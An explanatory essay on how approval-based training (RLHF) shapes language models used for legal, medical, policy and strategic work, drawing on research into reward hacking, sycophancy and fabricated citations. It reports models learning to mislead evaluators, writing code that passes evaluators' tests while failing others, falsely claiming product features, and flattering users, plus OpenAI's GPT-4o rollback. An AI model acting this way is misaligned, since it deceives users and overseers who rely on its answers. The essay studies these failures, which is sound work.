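# Deploying AI in law, medicine, policy and strategy after training mostly on human approval

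## What approval training is and which professional tasks can be checked

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the network in stages, one of which rewards answers that people rate highly. This works well as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Lawyers, doctors, civil servants and executives now use the same models for work that a rater often could not judge, and the person who acts on the answer often cannot judge it either. How much that matters depends on how developers use the ratings in training and how much of a professional's work anyone can test.

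### From raw text to rated answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each next token in a vast quantity of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the token that actually followed more probable. The network learns grammar, style and a great deal of factual knowledge this way, but the procedure does not favour expert writing over amateur writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Autoresearch* that the text spans every level of skill, from beginners' forum posts to expert prose, and that a pretrained model tends to continue a text at the level of skill it already shows.

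Further training stages turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and an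 algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from straying too far from the version that had imitated the contractors.

Approval training means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Its standard form is the InstructGPT recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human comparisons are still used. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 describes paid workers who help through "preference selection", and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

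The step from "people liked this one better" to a number rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in the form that language-model developers use. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

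$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give. Answer A gives a flat thirty days and cites a statute. Answer B explains that the period depends on the lease and local law. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of three points gives 95. In training, researchers run this calculation in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable.

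Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability at 0.73. This means no score stands for "true" or "good enough". If A and B both misstate the law, one of them still wins the comparison, and training still moves the model towards it. The score also doesn't record why raters chose A. They may have preferred it because it was right, because it was shorter, or because it sounded more confident. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the learned reward from an answer's true usefulness, which nobody observes. The reward is a noisy substitute for that usefulness, since contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

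Approval can still teach accuracy when raters can see the evidence. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Raters can catch inventions in these tasks by comparing the answer with the source, whereas someone rating a confident paragraph about maritime liens has no source to check it against.

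### Rewards from checkable tasks

Some tasks are checkable, meaning developers can test the result without relying on a person's impression. They can use a proof checker, a database of court decisions, or a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right one). Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, except that a program replaces the reward model and typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however persuasive it is.

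The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 largely this way. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone and had poor language skills, mixing languages in its text. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with verifiable rewards, then used imitation and preference-based training in the final stages to improve the prose. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, the two methods complement each other, since an automatic check usually measures quality narrowly and leaves out helpfulness, safety and tone.

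Developers now train models on a mixture of signals. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) using test cases and rule-based verifiers for tasks that are easy to check, and an AI grader with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) for tasks that are hard to check. "Mostly approval" is therefore a more accurate description of how models learn to write legal memos and give strategic advice than of how they learn to do algebra or write code.

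In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. According to Wei, it helps if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. This is a rule of thumb, but it fits the record so far. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described AI as superhuman on a range of verifiable tasks but still relatively weak on other tasks.

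### What makes a field a judgment domain

Law, medicine, public policy and business strategy are judgment domains. In these fields, raters lack the expertise or time to verify an answer, outcomes come late or never, and experts disagree. Each of these problems leaves training without a signal of whether an answer is correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what is correct, what a human evaluator rates as correct, and what the training score rewards. Establishing what is correct typically requires experts working without a time limit, often several per question, which costs too much at the scale of training. The ratings therefore come from individuals in a hurry. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, neither of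 which helps much with a question of contract law. Li and colleagues add that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings cannot reliably certify work that is better than those people could recognise. Developers can raise this limit by hiring lawyers and doctors instead, but specialists' time is scarce and each can rate only a few answers an hour.

Spending more money does not make outcomes arrive sooner. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Medicine has many real cases. For one experiment, Li and colleagues drew on a published catalogue of clinical practices that randomised trials later overturned. Doctors had used those practices and seen the patients afterwards, but could not settle from this whether the practices worked. In policy and strategy, the decisive comparison may never be available. A government that raises a tax cannot observe the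 same year without it.

Disagreement among experts is a different problem, because it leaves unclear what a perfect rater would say. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial AI tools for legal research, points out that legal questions often have no single clear answer, and that there may be no set of documents that settles a novel question. Agreement is modest even on simpler tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in preference training, the researchers who had designed the rating task picked the same text out of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

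### A legal brief, a triage decision and a business strategy

Some of the work in each of these fields can be checked. For example, a lawyer might quote an earlier decision in a brief, the written argument filed with a court, and claim that the decision supports the client's position.

Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists, and so can a program. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of language models' errors about American case law, tested models on 14 kinds of question, the simplest of which was whether a case exists. The researchers scored answers to this question automatically by comparing them with known records, and did the same for questions about which court decided a case and who wrote the opinion.

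A program can check whether a quotation is exact by searching the opinion for the words, which is how the same researchers scored quotations. This requires the full text of the opinion, not only the case name, and it will not show whether the next sentence retracts the point.

Automatic checking starts to fail when the question is whether a case's holding, meaning the rule on which the court actually decided it, supports a claim. *Large Legal Fictions* had no database of holdings to compare with, so it looked for contradictions among a model's own answers. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistency is weak evidence of correctness because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Hallucination-Free?* calls an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a real source that does not support what it says. In one example, Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, was asked for notable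 opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, although no such judge ever served. It returned a real case with a real citation, written by somebody else. The citation passes a check for existence, so to find the error a reader has to open the case, understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim. The paper describes such errors as potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

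Whether a legal argument is wise is partly a question of ordinary legal knowledge. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, sorts errors of doctrine into types: the model names the right legal concept but misstates one of its requirements, leaves out an exception that decides the case, or stretches a vague standard such as "unconscionability" past its accepted limits. A specialist can catch the first two with some reading, but specialists may disagree about whether a vague standard has been stretched too far. A lawyer also has to decide whether to make the argument at all, when conceding the point might have pleased the judge or a settlement might have served the client better. Winning does not prove that decision right, because weak arguments sometimes win and good ones lose.

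Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, can also be checked only in part. A nurse can look up whether a guideline says what the chatbot claims. Developers can write test cases with reference answers and count how often the model sends the patient to the right place. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that a sound emergency decision may also depend on whether the system sought and obtained the findings that justify it. A model that tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital may match the reference answer without having asked when the pain began. Real patients don't come with a reference answer, and recovery doesn't show that the advice was sound, because a patient recklessly told to wait until Monday may still recover.

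Less of a business strategy can be checked. An analyst can verify the competitor's prices, the source for the market's size and the arithmetic in the forecast. The forecast itself can't be tested for years, and by then the company will have changed its plans several times. Whether entering the market beat the alternatives remains unknown, since the company tried only one of them. Even small parts of such work are hard to grade as pass or fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) studies the rewording of search queries over financial documents, and finds that only a subject expert can judge whether a rewording is good, and that the judgment is a matter of degree.

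### Why invented cases make the news

Most of the errors that become public are ones that can be checked. When a brief cites an invented case, opposing counsel searches a database and finds no record of it, and the judge can state the error in a sentence that no one will dispute. But when a brief overlooks the legal exception that would help the client most, the client loses or settles for less, and nobody traces the result to the omission.

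Companies can also use "hallucination" in a narrow sense. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, appeared in one interview to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations. It also reports that a competitor, LexisNexis, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

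Visible errors such as invented citations do not show how common errors of judgment are, and errors of judgment may be rarer. Invented citations are also the easiest errors for developers to remove, because the checks that expose an invented case to a judge can also be used in training. The number of invented cases could therefore fall without any improvement in the arguments.

### Three conditions that must hold together

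Approval-trained models do unnoticed damage in professional work when the output is fluent, training gave no reliable signal of correctness for that kind of task, and nobody checks the output effectively in use. All three conditions are necessary. If a wrong memo isn't fluent, it looks wrong and is discarded. If training includes a reliable signal, the reward favours correct answers over ones that only sound correct, as it does for code that has to pass its tests. A lawyer who opens every cited case and knows the field well enough to notice what is missing can stop a bad argument, however well it reads.

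The condition about checks in use covers two situations. In the first, a conclusive check may not exist, as with the wisdom of an argument. In the second, a check exists but nobody does it, as when an invented case causes damage even though checking it takes a minute. A second look is not always an effective check either. A supervising partner who skims the draft for tone and plausibility applies the same test as a hurried rater in training, so a model trained to satisfy that rater will probably satisfy the partner too.

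## How training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Approval training rewards whatever raters like, including qualities unrelated to whether an answer is right. The training algorithm maximises only a score. Wen and colleagues describe that score as a proxy for the ratings of hurried people, and those ratings as a proxy for correctness.

### How the score can rise while correctness stays put

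Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, and the model hasn't learned the local law. During training it writes eight answers, all of them wrong. Some hedge, some state a number of days, and two state a number and cite a statute that doesn't exist. Raters have tended to prefer answers that cite statutes because those answers were more often right, and the reward model has learned this preference. It gives the two answers with invented statutes the highest scores, and the training algorithm makes similar answers more likely. After thousands of questions, the model cites statutes more often and its average score is higher, but it hasn't learned any more landlord law.

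If one of the eight answers had been right and the reward model had scored it highest, the same procedure would have made the model more likely to give that answer. Approval training therefore improves correctness when the model sometimes finds the right answer and the reward model scores it above the others. Otherwise, training can only reward answers for being more convincing.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A cited statute was a fair sign of a careful answer as long as nobody was optimising for cited statutes. Wen and colleagues apply the law to human approval, which becomes a less accurate measure once a model has been trained to obtain it.

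Some ways of gaming a score are fairly harmless because anyone who looks at the output can reject it. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarising system that was trained on a measure of word overlap and produced barely readable summaries that scored highly. Gaming is more harmful when the reward model has learned a weakness from the raters, because an output that exploits this weakness fools people as well as the reward model.

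Researchers have documented several such weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which people approved assertive but flawed answers, and other work in which they approved wordy but flawed ones. They also cite a model that came to write longer and worse answers after training on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. AI judges, which developers often use in place of people, can also favor longer answers. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose a wordy baseline over a more concise model in 69% of comparisons, although the concise model did better on an automatic test of whether an explanation implies the right answer. That test is a crude measure of a good explanation, so the result is stronger evidence about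 how the judge treats length than about how it treats logic.

Ratings also contain a lot of noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, received ratings across the whole scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and in 91% of cases they didn't notice. Noise obscures whatever information the ratings contain about correctness, though it doesn't by itself favour wrong answers. A developer who watches only the scores can also miss the problem. When Wu corrupted half of the preference data, picking the highest-scoring answer worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores kept rising as Wu selected from more answers.

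### The experiment of 2024

Wen and colleagues tested whether a standard training procedure, with no instruction to deceive anyone, would make a model better at misleading real people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness. Their results started this line of research, but a later critique has cast serious doubt on the size of the effects, so the numbers below are historical and don't measure today's models.

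In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even at the time.

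The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments for answers to this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Passing those tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The evaluators' correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

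For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after approval training. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

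| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

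If we assume for the middle row that half of a model's answers are wrong and that people accept 80% of the right ones, then out of 100 answers people accept 40 right ones and, before approval training, about 23 wrong ones, so 37% of the accepted answers are wrong. After training, they accept the same 40 right answers but about 35 wrong ones, which raises the share to 47%. The model looks better because approval has risen from 63 to 75 in 100, but a user who relies on approved answers is worse off.

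As far as the researchers could measure, evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. In the reading task, they used their full three minutes for both models. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either.

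In the paper's most informative experiment, a control reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people evaluate 160 of the questions again. This time correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed scores. This suggests that the earlier rise in false positives came from the flawed scores rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the reading task, however, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model's arguments remained poor and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

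### What the models learned

The model invented evidence before and after approval training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and looked like research afterwards. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic estimates, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the fragments do appear in the passage.

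The model's arguments also became more consistent after training. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed, but the trained model defended the same answer throughout. The original model's arguments also contained obvious errors about cause and effect, while the trained model's errors were subtle enough for evaluators to miss.

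In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed every evaluator test but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluators' tests immediately but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their tests, which the trained model's programs had become good at passing. A law partner who checks the first two citations in a brief and trusts the rest is relying on the same kind of test.

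Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers had deliberately trained another model, a "sleeper agent", to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. Probes had scored 99.3% on that model, where guessing would score 50%, but they did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. Methods that detect planted deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing by accident, perhaps because the model has no internal sign that anything is wrong.

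### A critique of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that a significant portion of the findings may come largely from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and the reward very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence there for the original claims, but they did not repeat the evaluation with people. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong forum version of the critique, Wen defended the set-up as realistic, but the reader was not persuaded.

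Chandna and colleagues dispute the evidence more than the mechanism. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in production systems. If they are right about the bugs, the experiment shows what happens when the training score is a very poor guide to correctness, which is consistent with the control that used true correctness as the reward. It doesn't show that a competently built reward model would do the same damage. The likely damage in legal memos or strategic advice depends on how well the scores for such work track correctness, and that is a worry even with bug-free code because the raters lack expertise and time.

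The experiment has other limits, which could make it either overstate or understate the problem. None of the evaluators was judging work in their own profession, they had minutes rather than hours, and they couldn't use a search engine or another AI system. A lawyer with a database and an afternoon would catch more errors. On the other hand, a current model writes far better arguments than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and readers who are good at spotting clumsy fallacies may be no better than other readers at spotting polished ones.

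### When the model has the facts

Wen's models often gave wrong answers because the questions were too hard for them. Approval training can also change what a model says about facts it has been given. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as support for 5G. The customer could see only the price. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked it, or not told either way.

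The researchers compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product did have the feature, the share rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. Even this improvement is part of the problem, because the trained model gave a positive answer almost regardless of the facts.

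To test whether the model could still identify the truth, Liang and colleagues presented the same facts as multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each option as a rough estimate of its "belief". Training reduced the accuracy of these estimates much less than that of the model's claims, so it had mostly weakened the link between what the model could report and what it did report. This may be why the finding looks different from the failed probes in Wen's experiment, where the model may never have learned the right answers for its claims to contradict.

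The study's design strongly favored untrue answers, because the goal was a satisfied customer and the truth was often disappointing. The model was again small, and an AI judge classified the claims. Still, the largest increase came where the assistant had no information, which is the usual situation in a forecast or a novel legal question. Factors other than approval training also affect calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

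### Sycophancy

A model can also earn approval by agreeing with the person asking. An executive who writes "I think we should enter the Brazilian market, can you check my reasoning?" has told the model which answer will please them. The tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

Researchers had traced sycophancy to preference data by 2023. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study from that year by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic. They found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Optimising a model for the learned preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

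Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a small preference among raters becomes a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model's possible answers either agree with it or correct it. In the simplest case every agreeing answer scores Δ points higher than every correcting one. An ideal version of approval training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a fixed factor:

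$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct it})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct it})} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores and away from the original model. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time and the gap is one point in favour of agreement. Agreement rises to 54% if β is 1 and to 76% if β is 2. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, and only the strength of the training differs. If the gap is instead one point in favour of correction and β is 1, agreement falls to 14%.

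The effect also depends on how likely the model was to agree in the first place. A model that agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time, because it knows the subject well, still agrees less than 3% of the time after moderate pressure of this kind. The shift is large when the model was already unsure. This suggests the problem will be worse for contested questions of strategy than for settled facts such as the boiling point of water.

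Whether the gap favours agreement depends on the average log-odds of the raters' preferences, a scale on which a lopsided preference weighs far more than a slight one. The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore still get less reward on average. Suppose there are ten pairs of answers, each with one that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 5% do. The nine slight preferences add up to about 1.8 and the firm rejection subtracts 2.9, so overall the reward favours correction. Raters can thus protect the training signal by recognising outrageous flattery and rejecting it almost unanimously. They will probably do so less often in a judgment domain, where flattery is harder to recognise.

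Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as a wrong answer the user admitted being unsure about. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the others. Selecting for approval therefore favoured the truth on most questions, but these were quiz questions with known answers, which are relatively easy for raters to judge.

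Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is mistaken, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because any misconception behind the question is then the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people, but they haven't tested this.

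They also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty can be just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. But to apply it, a developer has to know that the belief is false, which is feasible for quiz questions but much less so for the plan to enter Brazil.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

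The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The company said in an earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025).

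OpenAI had only weak warning signs before the launch. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' response. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured user approval, which the update had just trained the model to seek. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

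OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the episode shows that approval can mislead a developer about a full-size commercial model, which the experiments with small models could not show.

### What agreement does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When the community of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

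The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. Training on such ratings would reinforce the answers that distorted people's judgment.

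People also choose a sycophantic model after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic model reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. Yet participants in another of the paper's studies rated the two models about equally on practical advice and new perspectives.

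These studies concern friendships and family quarrels, and a lawyer reading a memo may be less eager for validation than someone in such a quarrel. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to policy work. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one with standing instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two with instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

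Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they gave the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Apparently the ordinary model was already about as agreeable as people wanted. A developer who judged the four versions by user ratings would have no reason to choose the accurate one.

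Evidence of harm was harder to find. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. In a companion study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the final emails were about equally good with every version. Both tasks were short and fairly easy, so bad advice could do little damage. The researchers also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

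Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If the phrasing was the problem, developers could train models to correct people more tactfully and keep both accuracy and approval. If people mark down even polite disagreement, training on user ratings will keep pushing models towards agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answers in their study and found that a warm, human-sounding style neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of sycophancy on people's judgment. A cooler tone therefore won't make sycophancy harmless, but the finding doesn't show whether people would welcome correction if the model phrased it more warmly.

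## Why models state guesses as if they were facts

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot with no legal database for a federal case supporting an argument. American case citations follow a strict pattern of two parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. This pattern appears very often in the model's pretraining data, so the model reproduces the form almost perfectly. After a volume number, it gives nearly all its probability to an abbreviation such as "F.3d", and after the abbreviation, it gives nearly all its probability to numbers.

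The next number depends on what the model has stored. For a famous case, one page number gets most of the probability. For an obscure or nonexistent case, the probability is spread over hundreds of plausible numbers, and the program that generates the text picks one anyway. The reader sees only the number, which looks the same whether the model gave it a 99% chance or a 1% chance. The model then continues from each invented detail, so the court and the year tend to fit the invented names. The model could write "I know of no such case", but the briefs and judgments it was trained on hardly ever contain that sentence where a citation belongs. The result is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, study or document that does not exist.

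In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none was right. When a model's answers to the same question disagree, it is probably guessing, but a user who asks only once can't see the disagreement.

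### Why pretraining produces false details

Errors in the training text explain some of these inventions. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would invent details even if every sentence in that text were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random falsehoods of the same form. Any language model can take the quiz if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

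$$\text{errors in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{errors on the quiz} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of possible errors}} \;-\; \delta$$

If a person's birthday never appears in the text, the model can only guess on the quiz and gets half the questions about that person wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, so any date the model writes for this person will almost always be wrong. This matches the odds for a date picked at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365. The fraction in the formula is small because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones.

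The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text it learned from. A model with a large δ can escape the limit, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large mismatch could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

A model has more of these gaps when more facts appear only rarely in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once, for example, should expect to find many new ones. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals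 appear often. Page numbers in law reports are like birthdays, because a model can't work them out from the details of the dispute.

Citations don't fit this account perfectly. Authors, libraries and other papers mention a publication many times, so references should seldom be one-off facts, yet models often invent them. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores such details less well than a database of titles does. This explanation is plausible, but the formula doesn't prove it.

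The argument also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind it counts as fact whatever the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The theory doesn't mean that a finished product must make things up. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues note, but it would be of little use to a lawyer with a new question.

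### Why tests reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests give developers little reason to train for it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking such an exam, scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale might still place "I don't know" below an answer rated "fair" that contains factual errors.

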